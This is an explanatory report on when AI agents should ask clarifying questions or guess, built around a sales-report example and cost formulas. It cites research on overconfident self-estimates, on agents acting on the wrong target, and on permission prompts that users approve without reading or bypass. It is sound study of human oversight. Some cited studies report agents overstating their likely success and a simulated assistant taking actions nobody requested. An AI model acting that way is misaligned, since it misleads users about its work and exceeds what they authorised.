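If the agent has taken 30 actions on the sales report and 12 of them depend on the time zone, an answer about the time zone can be worth at most 60% of what it was worth at the start. This limit assumes the agent can't undo those 12 actions, which is too pessimistic for edits to a file.

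The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded, so success on a single attempt would be lower. MCP-Atlas tests agents on short jobs with many tools, and SWE-Bench Pro tests them on repairs to real software. A missing goal means the agent doesn't know what to deliver, and a missing input means it doesn't know which data to use.

| When the agent got the fact | Goal, MCP-Atlas | Input, MCP-Atlas | Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | Input, SWE-Bench Pro |
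|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| At 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| At 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| At 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| At 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| At 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

On MCP-Atlas, a missing goal did little harm if the agent learned it 10% of the way through a job, but by 30% most of the benefit of learning it was gone. These jobs take only 6 to 20 actions, so 10% means after the first action or two. Gulati and colleagues conclude that supplying missing inputs stays useful for longer, until about halfway.

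The samples are too small to support precise cut-off points. The MCP-Atlas goal column rests on 18 pairings of a task with a model, so the fall from 0.78 to 0.50 means 9 successes instead of 14. The evidence that inputs stay useful until halfway is even weaker. The success rate was 0.36 when inputs were supplied at 50% and 0.33 when they were never supplied, a difference of less than one pairing out of 28.

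Results also differed between benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, an agent that learned the goal 90% of the way through the task still did much better than one that never learned it. This contradicts the paper's claim in its summary that supplying any kind of fact after the midpoint is worse than never supplying it. On a third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, agents succeeded at most 29% of the time even with full instructions, so timing could make little difference. The time zone probably belongs in a fourth category, background knowledge about the company, which had only 5 pairings on MCP-Atlas and 12 on SWE-Bench Pro. The models tested were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, and newer ones have since replaced them.

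A simpler measure is the number of actions an agent took before the message arrived but did not take when it had full instructions. This number also rose as the fact arrived later. On TheAgentCompany, these extra actions made up none of the work before the message when it arrived at the 10% mark, and 21.7% when it arrived at the 90% mark. On SWE-Bench Pro, they rose from 0.7 actions to 10.4. These figures are an upper limit on waste, because some of the extra actions were exploration that helped the agent later.

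In 300 separate sessions on TheAgentCompany, the agents could decide for themselves whether and when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. By the time these agents asked, they had often done work that the answer could make useless, so the user would bear both C and part of L. This problem is separate from the timing of delivery, because a question that reaches the employee between tasks may still come too late for the report.

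### Gaps that cost little

An agent can also fill a gap wrongly, or not fill it at all, without doing harm. *LHAW* sorts its incomplete tasks by whether the gap makes the agent fail, the agent produces something valid but unintended, or the agent succeeds anyway. The sales report could fall into any of these three groups. If every shop closes at three in the afternoon, UTC and Pacific time give the same winter totals. If the agent rounds to whole dollars when the employee wanted cents, the report is still usable.

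The results from *Ask or Assume?* suggest that missing details are often harmless in software tasks. According to the blog post, the pair of agents asked nothing on 31.2% of the tasks and solved 76.9% of those. The agent that could never ask solved 77.6% of the same tasks, so the pair lost nothing by not asking. These figures imply that the agent that could never ask solved only about 44% of the remaining tasks, where the pair asked questions and solved 66%. The missing details therefore mattered mainly in the tasks where the pair asked.

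Even a gap that makes an attempt fail a test may be harmless to the user. In two of the DeepSWE tasks that *TestJack* examines closely, every attempt failed the audit's extra test. They failed only because the test accepted only one of two sensible readings of the prompt, when a user might have been happy with either.

Some errors matter but take almost no time to reverse. If the agent puts the columns in the wrong order, the employee sees it at once and drags them into place, so L is perhaps a minute. A benchmark would count this as a failure, just as it would a wrong time zone. Benchmark failure rates therefore help estimate how often guesses go wrong, which the break-even calculation also needs, but they are almost no help in estimating L.

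### Harm that cannot be undone

Some actions can't be undone. Anthropic looked at 998,481 tool calls, the individual actions that agents take through its programming interface, and estimated that 0.8% of them, or about 8,000, were irreversible actions such as sending an email to a customer.

The share of jobs that include an irreversible action could be much higher than 0.8%, because one job can involve many actions. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. Irreversible actions probably cluster in certain jobs, which would make the true share lower. Anthropic could not measure that share because it could not link separate calls into whole jobs.

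The 0.8% could also be too high or too low. Claude classified the calls, as it did the reasons why Claude Code stopped, this time from the immediate context of each call. Some calls came from tests with nothing real at stake, which would make the estimate too high. Long coding jobs contribute many calls each, mostly edits that are easy to reverse, so the share may be higher for agents that handle customers or payments. The data cover one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. A reversible action may also still do a lot of harm, as the month of wrong sales reports did.

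Irreversible harm is most likely when the agent guesses what to act on. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested coding agents on 69 groups of tasks, based on real incidents, that involved running and maintaining software systems. Agents acted on the wrong thing mainly when the instructions did not make the target clear. Hints about how much damage an action could do only weakly affected their behaviour, so a designer can't rely on agents to be more careful when L is higher.

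If the harm has a price, L can include it. Suppose a wrong sales total has a one-in-fifty chance of making the company miss a supplier payment, with a $1,500 penalty. At $30 an hour, $1,500 is worth 3,000 minutes, so the risk adds 0.02 × 3,000 = 60 minutes to L, raising it from 40 minutes to 100.

The harm from losing the only copy of a customer's records, or publishing someone's medical history, can't sensibly be measured in minutes. Asking for permission before such an action is safer than relying on an estimate of L. In the sales report example, the agent can rebuild every chart after a wrong guess, and the only step it can't undo is emailing the figures to the sales team. If the employee confirms the time zone before the first email goes out, a wrong guess can waste some work without misleading anyone.

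## Deciding between asking and guessing

An agent that guesses the time zone causes a loss of L only if the guess is wrong. If the chance of that is p, guessing loses p × L minutes on average, while asking loses C minutes whatever the employee replies. As long as the reply is always correct, asking is better when:

p × L > C

Dividing both sides by L gives the break-even probability, C / L. The agent should ask if p, the probability that its best guess is wrong, is higher than C / L. An agent that gives Pacific time a 70% chance, Eastern time 20% and UTC 10% would guess Pacific, so its p is 30%.

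### The break-even probability

The time-zone question came to 1.15, 4 or 16 minutes, depending on whether the employee needed 15 seconds, 5 minutes or 25 minutes to get back into the budget memo. The table gives the break-even probability for each total at three values of L.

| | L = 4 minutes | L = 40 minutes | L = 4,000 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| C = 1.15 | 29% | 3% | 0.03% |
| C = 4 | 100% | 10% | 0.1% |
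| C = 16 | Never ask | 40% | 0.4% |

In the middle column, changing only the interruption figure moves the threshold from about 3% to 40%. When p is 30%, guessing loses 12 minutes on average, so the agent should ask if C is 1.15 or 4 but guess if C is 16. A designer who mistook the 25-minute return time for recovery time would therefore make the agent guess, and each guess would lose, on average, 8 to 11 minutes more than asking.

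The exact value of C matters less in the other two columns. If a mistake takes 4 minutes to fix, such as badly ordered columns, the agent should usually guess. If a mistake forced the company to withdraw published accounts, the loss might be 4,000 minutes, or about 67 hours. The agent should then ask at any of the three values of C unless it is at least 99.6% sure of its guess.

### When the answer may be wrong

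People sometimes misread a question or don't know the answer. If a chance e of error remains after asking, the agent should ask when:

(p − e) × L > C

With e at 5%, C at 4 and L at 40, asking is worthwhile only if p exceeds 0.05 + 0.10, or 15%, instead of the 10% required when e is zero. If e is as large as p, asking isn't worthwhile, however small C is.

The best measurements of e come from online shopping. In *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems* (Zou, Kanoulas and Liu, 2020), paid volunteers read a product description and then answered yes-or-no questions about the product from memory. They were wrong 17.3% of the time and unsure 9.6% of the time in one version of the experiment, and wrong 12.2% and unsure 9.5% of the time in the other. *Learning to Ask* (2024) reports similar rates, with 12% wrong and 11% unsure, but *Towards Question-based Recommender Systems* (2020)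 reports only 1.5% wrong and 3.5% unsure.

An unsure reply leaves the agent with its original guess. If w is the share of wrong replies and u the share of unsure ones, p has to exceed (w + C / L) / (1 − u) for asking to be better than guessing. When C / L is 10%, the threshold is 12% at the lowest of these error rates and 30% at the highest.

An employee probably knows the company's time zone better than a volunteer remembers a product page. But the wording of a question also matters, since a few questions in the study by Zou and colleagues got wrong answers almost every time. Wrong answers took about as long as right ones (7.1 seconds compared with 6.6), so an agent can't tell them apart by response time.

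### Doing nothing, asking or acting

Software designers were comparing these options by expected value long before language models. In 1999, Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described LookOut, a program that read a user's email and helped schedule meetings. From the text of each message, LookOut estimated the chance g that the user wanted to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or go ahead and fill in an appointment. Each option has this expected value:

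g × (value if the user wants an appointment) + (1 − g) × (value if the user does not)

The values in this example are invented, on Horvitz's scale from 0 to 1.

| | User wants an appointment | User does not |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Fill in an appointment | 1.0 | 0.4 |

If g is 50%, doing nothing is worth 0.75 on average, asking 0.85 and acting 0.70, so LookOut should ask. Doing nothing and asking are equally good when 1 − 0.5g = 0.8 + 0.1g, so when g is 33%. By the same method, asking and acting are equally good when g is 80%. LookOut should therefore do nothing below 33%, ask between 33% and 80%, and act above 80%.

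The thresholds depend on the user's situation. An unwanted appointment window is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work. If that reduces the value of an unwanted window from 0.4 to 0.2, LookOut should not act without asking until g reaches 86%.

The employee has asked for the sales report, so the agent can't choose to do nothing, and only the threshold between asking and acting applies. This threshold is the break-even rule in another form. The agent should act without asking if its confidence is above 1 − C / L, which is 90% when C is 4 and L is 40.

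### The value of information

The break-even rule assumes that every wrong guess is equally bad and that asking always resolves the uncertainty. Both assumptions may be false when there are several possible answers. The value of information handles these cases by comparing the average loss if the agent acts now with the average loss if it acts after hearing the answer.

Suppose the agent gives Pacific time a 60% chance, Eastern time 30% and UTC 10%. Confusing Pacific with Eastern loses only 20 minutes, because it moves just a few late sales to another day. Confusing either with UTC loses 100 minutes. The best guess is Pacific, which loses 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 16 minutes on average.

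| Question | Average loss after the answer | Value of the question | Value minus C (4 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of the three is it? | 0 | 16 | 12 |
| Is it UTC? | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Is it Pacific? | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Should the title be blue? | 16 | 0 | −4 |

If the agent asks whether the time zone is UTC and the employee says no, Pacific then has a two-thirds chance of being right. Guessing Pacific at that point loses 6.7 minutes on average, and since the employee says no 90% of the time, the overall average loss is 6 minutes. The agent was less uncertain whether the time zone was UTC than whether it was Pacific, but ruling out UTC is more useful because that mistake loses much more time. A method that picked the question that reduced uncertainty most would ask about Pacific, which is the worse question.

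A fact can matter to the company without affecting the agent's decision. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, give an example from a sweet factory, where a change in the price of glucose syrup reduces the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800. The most profitable recipe is the same at either price, so the agent has no reason to ask about the price. A change in the price of maltose does alter the recipe.

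Dong and colleagues, in *Value of Information*, adapted this calculation for language models. The model lists what the user might want, gives each possibility a probability, and writes a few multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. For each question, it simulates the possible replies, updates its probabilities for each reply, and works out how good its best action would then be. It asks the most valuable question and repeats these steps until no question's value exceeds a fixed penalty for asking.

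The researchers tested the algorithm with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in four domains. The model had to guess which of 100 animals someone had in mind, diagnose one of 15 diseases, predict which of three flights a traveller would choose, or shop from an incomplete request. A correct diagnosis earned 10 points and a correct animal guess earned 1. The alternatives included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's confidence reached a set level, and they were tuned by trying many settings. The algorithm needed no tuning and matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

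Two games show why stakes matter as well as confidence. In the diagnosis game, stopping at 90% confidence would have led an agent to the wrong disease after nine questions, but the algorithm kept asking and found the right one after thirteen. In the animal game, the algorithm guessed correctly after eight questions, although the model was only 55% confident.

The algorithm did worse when questions were expensive. These are the scores for Gemini in the two guessing games combined:

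| Cost per question | Value of information | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (ask nothing) |

The largest lead, 1.36 points at a cost of 0.05, is also uncertain, because the paper's detailed results for the same model, games and cost show a lead of only 0.26 (4.05 for the algorithm and 3.79 for the best alternative).

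Dong and colleagues chose the penalty for each question themselves and did not measure any user's time. A penalty of 0.05 is 5% of the reward in the animal game and 0.5% of the reward for a diagnosis. If a question takes 4 minutes and a wrong guess wastes 40 minutes, the ratio is 10%, the same as in the animal game with a penalty of 0.10, where the algorithm fell behind. In customer-service tasks, where the burden on users was measured differently, a version of the method adapted by Zhang and colleagues did not reduce the demand on users' attention.

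The algorithm also looks only one question ahead, so it can overlook facts that matter in combination. In a transport task from Tang and colleagues, a 25-minute limit on each passenger's ride did not by itself change the best plan. Once the agent knew the other missing facts, however, not knowing the limit could make the plan about 14% worse. An agent that valued each question separately at the start would see no reason to ask about the limit.

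### Alternatives to both

The agent can also look for the answer, report its assumption or do other work first. The table compares these options for the sales report, with C set to 4 minutes. A wrong guess that the agent doesn't report loses 100 minutes on average, as in the case where the employee missed 30% of errors for a month.

| Option | Average loss if p = 10% | Average loss if p = 30% |
|---|---|---|
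| Guess and say nothing | 10 | 30 |
| Ask now | 4 | 4 |
| Search the records, then ask if that fails | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Guess and report the assumption | 3.0 | 8.8 |
| Lay out the page, then ask when the employee next opens the agent's window | 1 | 1 |

The search row assumes the agent searches for 10 minutes, which counts as 0.6 minutes of the employee's time, and finds the answer half the time. Given these times, a search is worth trying before a question if it has more than a 15% chance of success (0.6 / 4). Some designers make searching first a rule. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) instructs its model not to ask about anything it can retrieve with its tools.

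Records can be out of date, however, and they may be about a different question. One agent that Zhang and colleagues tested sometimes treated the options on a product page as the shopper's preferences. Last year's report shows which time zone the company used then, and the employee may have asked for a new report because the old one was wrong.

Reporting the assumption reduces L. For example, the agent could write "Days run from midnight to midnight, Pacific time" at the top of the report. The table's figures are based on an employee who spends 6 seconds reading that line, notices a wrong time zone nine times in ten, and then needs 21 minutes to correct the agent and check the new version. L falls from 100 minutes to about 29, and reporting the assumption beats asking now if p is below about 13%. It is unsuitable if the agent is about to email the report to the whole sales team, because the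 employee would read the line too late.

An experiment in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) supports acting first when mistakes are easy to correct. Its agent, REVOIR, compares the value of asking with the value of acting and then hearing a correction. When simulated users could correct its answers to ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked less and needed fewer questions and corrections in total than the other methods. The break-even rule predicts this because, if a correction takes no longer than an answer, L is no larger than C and asking first can't save time.

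But real users may not correct an agent so helpfully. Tang and colleagues had 19 people play an operator who knew facts the agent lacked. After the agent submitted a wrong plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have fixed it, compared with 7% of a simulated operator's replies. It may help if the agent states its assumption explicitly, because the employee then only has to say whether one statement is true and doesn't have to work out why a total looks odd.

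Doing other work first has the lowest loss in the table because the agent then asks its question when the employee has already turned to it. The work can also show the agent what to ask. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid three to five gaps in each of 300 programming and database tasks. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the task description.

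An agent can sometimes delay asking about a missing rule, but rarely about the goal. In the software repair tasks that Gulati and colleagues used, agents that learned a missing rule 10% of the way through succeeded in 81% of cases. Those that learned it 90% of the way through succeeded in 68%, compared with 56% for those that never learned it.

### When the agent misjudges p

All of these calculations need a value for p, which agents estimate poorly. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked models to review finished solutions to 100 software tasks and estimate the chance that each was correct. GPT-5.2-Codex predicted 73% success on average when the true rate was 35%. Gemini 3 Pro predicted 77% when it was 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 61% when it was 27%.

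GPT-5.2-Codex was in effect estimating a 27% chance of failure when the actual rate was 65%. An error of that size doesn't change the decision if the break-even probability is 10%, because the agent should ask either way, but at 40% the agent would guess when it should ask. These estimates were for failure of the whole task, which can happen even if every assumption is right, so the error for a single assumption could be larger or smaller.

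A developer can correct a model's average prediction by comparing past predictions with what happened. This reduced GPT-5.2-Codex's average calibration error from 42 percentage points to 1, but it can't help the model tell good solutions from bad ones. Given one correct and one incorrect solution, the model rated the correct one higher only 58% of the time, while chance would give 50%. After the correction, the model would give nearly every task about a 65% chance of failure, so an agent using that figure would either always ask or never ask.

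The results are no better for data analysis, which is closer to the sales report. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026), an agent predicted how often repeating an analysis with slightly different but reasonable choices would lead to a more positive conclusion. Its predictions correlated only moderately with the actual frequencies (0.34) when the data contained a real effect, and barely (0.18) when the data contained none.

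An agent may also fail to notice that it is guessing, and then it never estimates p. In tests by Trinh and colleagues, four models asked about only 14% to 61% of the gaps in the information for database tasks and 24% to 36% for programming tasks. Each model solved at least 86% of the database tasks when given full information, but at most 39% when it had to ask for what was missing.

Results published by Tang and colleagues in November 2026 suggest that newer models still have trouble choosing what to ask. The researchers paired facts that change the best plan with similar facts that do not. For example, one vehicle's 10:00 return deadline changes the plan, but another vehicle's 10:40 deadline does not. Four models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that did not. Their first plans were unworkable on 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they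 had every fact from the start.

Until agents estimate p better, a designer can use past records to set it for each type of question. If 12 of the agent's last 40 guesses about business definitions were wrong, 30% is a more trustworthy estimate of p for those questions than one based on the agent's stated confidence.

### When users misjudge L, or other people bear it

Users can also misjudge L, for instance by forgetting wrong guesses that were discovered late. If C is 4 minutes and the employee estimates L at 40 minutes instead of 100, the agent will use a threshold of 10% instead of 4%. It will then guess when p is between 4% and 10%, even though it should ask.

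LookOut let users set its thresholds directly, so they didn't have to estimate minutes, but a threshold still implies how large L is relative to C. Someone who tells an agent to ask whenever it is less than 95% sure is treating a wrong guess as 20 times as bad as a question, which is a C / L of 5%. Software could show this ratio next to the setting so the user could judge whether it seems right.

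The person who answers the question may also not be the one who suffers from a wrong guess. In the tasks that Tang and colleagues describe, an operator talks to the agent, but drivers or nurses have to work to the resulting schedule. In the sales report example, telling people and revisiting decisions took 120 of the 240 minutes lost to a late discovery. If shop managers do that work, the employee's average loss is 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 120 = 64 minutes instead of 100.

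The break-even probability is then about 6% for the employee alone and 4% for the company. If p is 5%, guessing saves the employee time but loses time for the company as a whole. REVOIR avoids this problem only because it assumes a single user whose interests the agent shares. An employer that wants the agent to count other people's time has to set L itself, since the employee can't be expected to know how long a manager spends redoing a rota.

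### Checking past decisions

A team can check whether its thresholds are working by having the agent record its guess before asking each question. The share of answers that differ from the guess is an estimate of p for the questions the agent asked.

Suppose 8 of 100 answers differed. With C at 4 and L at 40, the questions took 400 minutes and prevented 320 minutes of repairs, so on this record the agent asked too often. But with only 100 answers, the true rate could easily be between 4% and 15%. That range includes the break-even probability of 10%, so the team should collect more answers before changing the threshold.

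An agent's guesses can be checked by counting how often the user reverses them. If the user reversed 6 of 200 guesses, the visible error rate is 3%. But if users notice only 70% of errors at the first review, the true number is probably about 8.6, or 4.3%. With L at 100 and C at 4, the agent should ask when the error rate is above 4%, so guessing seems right based on the visible rate but slightly wrong after the correction.

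An agent can estimate how often its confident guesses are wrong by asking the user about a random one in twenty of the cases in which it would normally guess. Answers to its past questions can't provide this estimate, because it asks mainly when it is unsure. The extra questions take some of the user's time, but the estimate doesn't depend on anyone noticing the errors.

The same records can be used to score the agent's stated confidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) uses the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the stated probability of success and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better. An agent that is 90% sure scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. An agent that is right 70% of the time averages 0.25 if it always says 90%, but 0.21 if it always says 70%, so it scores better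 when its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

Hathidara used this score to train a small model that played text-based household games. The average gap between its confidence and its success rate fell from 42 percentage points to below 12. The model learned to recognise tasks it would fail, but it had more trouble telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. A company's agent could likewise identify time zones as risky without being able to identify which of its time-zone guesses is wrong.

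The agent should keep separate counts for each kind of question. The 8 answers out of 100 that differed from the default might be 1 out of 80 about layout and 7 out of 20 about business definitions. The agent should then stop asking about layout, where its default is wrong about 1% of the time, and keep asking about definitions, where its default is wrong 35% of the time.

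## Limiting how many questions an agent asks

The break-even rule evaluates each question separately. Suppose the agent building the sales report asks twelve questions in an afternoon, and each one satisfies the rule. The employee may read the first few carefully but answer the last few by picking the first option. Those later questions would still interrupt work on the budget memo but prevent fewer wrong guesses, so twelve questions would have less than twelve times the benefit of one.

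This decline in attention to a repeated prompt is called habituation. A designer can limit it with an interruption budget, which caps how many optional questions an agent may ask in one task.

### Approving without reading

Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026.

If 97 out of 100 commands are safe, a careful reviewer will approve 97 of them, so the 97% approval rate doesn't show carelessness by itself. The contrast with plans is also hard to interpret. People may read plans more closely, as Anthropic suggests, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with, and they can reject a safe one because they want something else.

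A better test is to show people a command they ought to reject. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) stopped it. About 17% stopped it when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

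Anthropic, the vendor, ran this study itself and published it to support its switch to auto mode. The testers had no code of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than developers at work. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Anthropic doesn't report whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random. If testers who clicked quickly got through more prompts, they would make up more of the group tested later, which could explain some of the fall from 17% to 5% without any change in attention.

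Even early in a session, about 83% of testers approved the command. Habituation within the session can't explain most of those approvals, although testers may have already formed the habit using other software.

The fall still affects whether an agent should ask. Suppose one command in 200 would cause damage that takes 240 minutes to repair, and each prompt takes the user 6 seconds. If users stopped every bad command, a prompt would save 72 seconds on average. If they stop 17%, it saves about 12 seconds, which is still more than the 6 it takes. At 5%, it saves less than 4 seconds, so it is no longer worth showing. Prompts early in the session also reduce the attention users give to later ones.

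Too many prompts can also lead users to switch them off. Anthropic reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. Most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 agent users said they clicked "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that automatic approval played a part in 80 of the 290 reports it examined.

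Some prompts are hard to judge even with full attention. One example in that study asks for permission to run a setup script, which looks routine, but doesn't show what the script will do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, therefore warns against treating repeated approval as a lasting preference. An agent that stops asking about a type of action after fifty approvals may be relying on approvals the user gave without thinking.

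### Earlier evidence from warnings

Researchers studied habituation to security warnings long before people supervised AI agents. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain-imaging study in which people's response to a warning was weaker the second time they saw it and kept falling with each repetition.

The most useful experiment for agents is in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018). For three weeks, 102 students chose, installed and ranked three phone apps each weekday. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app could do. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that could charge their credit card, delete their photos, record them at any time or sell their browsing data.

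Students whose warnings always looked the same rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 55% at the end. They saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so people can become habituated to even a few prompts a day. Among students whose warnings kept changing in appearance, for example in colour or animation, the rate fell only from 87% to 76%. Students also did somewhat better after at least a day without warnings.

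*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and they wrote 22% fewer comments per review in their last tenth of reviews than in their first. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, but they can't rule out that the agents' code improved, which would also give reviewers less to comment on. Approval rates are therefore weaker evidence of habituation than results from a study where the right response stays the same throughout.

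*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017), a study of medical software, distinguishes two reasons people may stop paying attention to alerts. They may become desensitised to a repeated alert, or they may be overloaded by too much work and too many uninformative alerts. Changing how a prompt looks might help with desensitisation, but an overloaded user needs fewer prompts.

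Fewer prompts may not be enough either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or denied every action. Another first set standing rules to allow, ask about or never permit four kinds of action, such as spending money.

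The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people who set them blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% in the group that saw every prompt. When the assistant asked them about such an action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the other group. Part of that gap arises because people who had chosen "never" didn't see those prompts. But the blocking rate includes actions the rules blocked automatically, so this can't explain why it was lower. Setting rules may have made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Some of the rules group also joined after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

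All of this evidence concerns prompts that people can dismiss by approving. "Which time zone should I use?" can't be answered by clicking "approve", so the employee has to think at least briefly. But if the agent writes "I'll use UTC unless you object", the question is much more like a permission prompt. No study cited here measures how much people's answers to an agent's clarifying questions worsen over an afternoon.

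### Charging more for bad questions

A cap treats all questions alike, although some are much more tiresome than others. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured attention with a score that starts at 1 for each question and adds up to two surcharges:

attention cost = 1 + (1 − r / 20) + (1 − v / 10)

Here r is a readability score from 0 to 20, and v is a score from 0 to 10 for how worthwhile the question is. A question is worthwhile if the answer is missing from the conversation, the agent can't look it up, the task needs it and the user can supply it. A language model assigns both scores without seeing the user's reply.

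Suppose the time-zone question scores 18 for readability and 9 for value. Its cost is 1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1.2 units. Now suppose the agent asks which shops the company owns, though it could open a file that lists them. If this question is just as readable but scores 1 for value, its cost is 1 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 2.0 units. A question's cost can never exceed 3 units. These units aren't minutes, and the formula doesn't include what the user was doing when the question arrived, so it measures the quality of the question, which is only part of C.

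To check the score, two professional annotators compared pairs of conversations and chose the more tiring one. When both conversations had the same number of questions, the annotators agreed with the score in 75% of the cases where they had a preference. Nearly all of this agreement came from the value surcharge, which suggests that people mind a pointless question more than a slightly clumsy one. Readability alone did little better than chance, but the pairs differed little in readability.

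### What a budget saves and loses

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on 382 tasks in retail, airline and telecom support and in online shopping. GPT-5.5 played the user, who opened with a general request and gave details only when asked. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 optional questions per task. The researchers then capped these questions at one, two or three per task and measured reward, the benchmark's score for the finished task, on a scale from 0 to 100.

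| Limit | Attention cost saved | Reward | Share of reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 100% | 35.4 | 72% | 0% |
| One | 73% | 42.3 | 86% | 49% |
| Two | 52% | 45.4 | 92% | 71% |
| Three | 36% | 46.6 | 94% | 80% |
| No limit | 0% | 49.4 | 100% | 100% |

The fourth column makes budgets look better than they are, because an agent that asked nothing would still keep 72% of the reward. The last column shows only the improvement from asking, and an agent limited to one question lost half of it.

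Whether the three-question budget saves time depends on C. The budget prevented 0.94 questions per task and reduced the reward by 2.8 points, or about 3 points for each question prevented. If we treat reward as the chance of success and assume a failed task loses 100 minutes, preventing a question loses about 3 minutes on average. The budget therefore saves time if a question takes 4.36 minutes, as it did when the employee needed 5 minutes to get back into the memo, but wastes time if a question takes 1.51 minutes, the figure based on laboratory resumption lags.

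The savings also depend on what counts as a question. A message with several questions counted once, and the share of such messages rose from 52% without a limit to 64% with a limit of one. Agents still asked far fewer separate questions (1.7 per task instead of 5.4). Requests that company policy required, such as checking a customer's identity, didn't count. When Zhang and colleagues added one unit for each such request, the savings fell to 38%, 27% and 17%.

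The right limit also varied with the type of work. In online shopping, a limit of one question kept 93% of the gain from asking, partly because a single message can ask about size, colour and price. In the other three domains, it kept only 20% to 35%. With a limit of three, the shopping agents' attention cost was 10% higher than with no limit. A limit can't itself make an agent ask more, so the likely cause is the instruction telling the agent it could ask up to three questions.

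### Asking sparingly and estimating value

A simpler approach is to tell the agent that questions take up the user's time and that it should ask only when it can't proceed otherwise. This instruction reduced attention cost by just 16% and reward by 2.4 points. At equal attention cost, reward did not differ reliably from reward under a budget, so the instruction doesn't seem to have made the agents choose worse questions. Its main weakness was that it did little to limit how many they asked.

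Zhang and colleagues also tested a gate that used a value-of-information calculation to screen the agent's clarification requests. The gate increased attention cost by 4% and reduced reward by 2 points. In a follow-up with three GPT models, the researchers gave the gate the same cap as the ordinary budget. Agents with the gate asked questions about as often as agents with the ordinary budget, but the judge scored their questions 8.8 points lower out of 100, and they earned 4.6 fewer reward points at equal attention cost.

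This result counts against the gate, but not against the break-even rule. The gate estimated how much an answer would raise the model's confidence in its leading interpretation, not how much it would improve the outcome. Its estimates were also unreliable, since they did not correlate with the judge's scores for the questions the gate approved. Zhang and colleagues say these results apply to their adaptation of the method, not to Dong and colleagues' original.

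Asking more questions can also make the agent perform worse. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* found that some clarification improved success on airline and retail tasks, but too much was counterproductive. It attributes this to redundant exchanges distracting the agent. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that agents with no limit on questions earned the highest reward on average.

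### Checking a question before sending it

An agent with a cap on its questions can still waste them, so Zhang and colleagues added a review step with a memory. The software stores the user's replies word for word and summarizes the agent's progress and what its tools have found. When the agent proposes a question, a second call to the same model checks it against these records and approves it, replaces it with a better one or blocks it.

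Under the same caps, the review reduced attention cost by another 13% but also lowered reward by 0.8 points. It removed 20% of the questions that the judge had scored 4 or lower out of 10, but only 5% of those scored 8 or higher. It added about 8 seconds of computing per task, much less time than a typical interruption takes.

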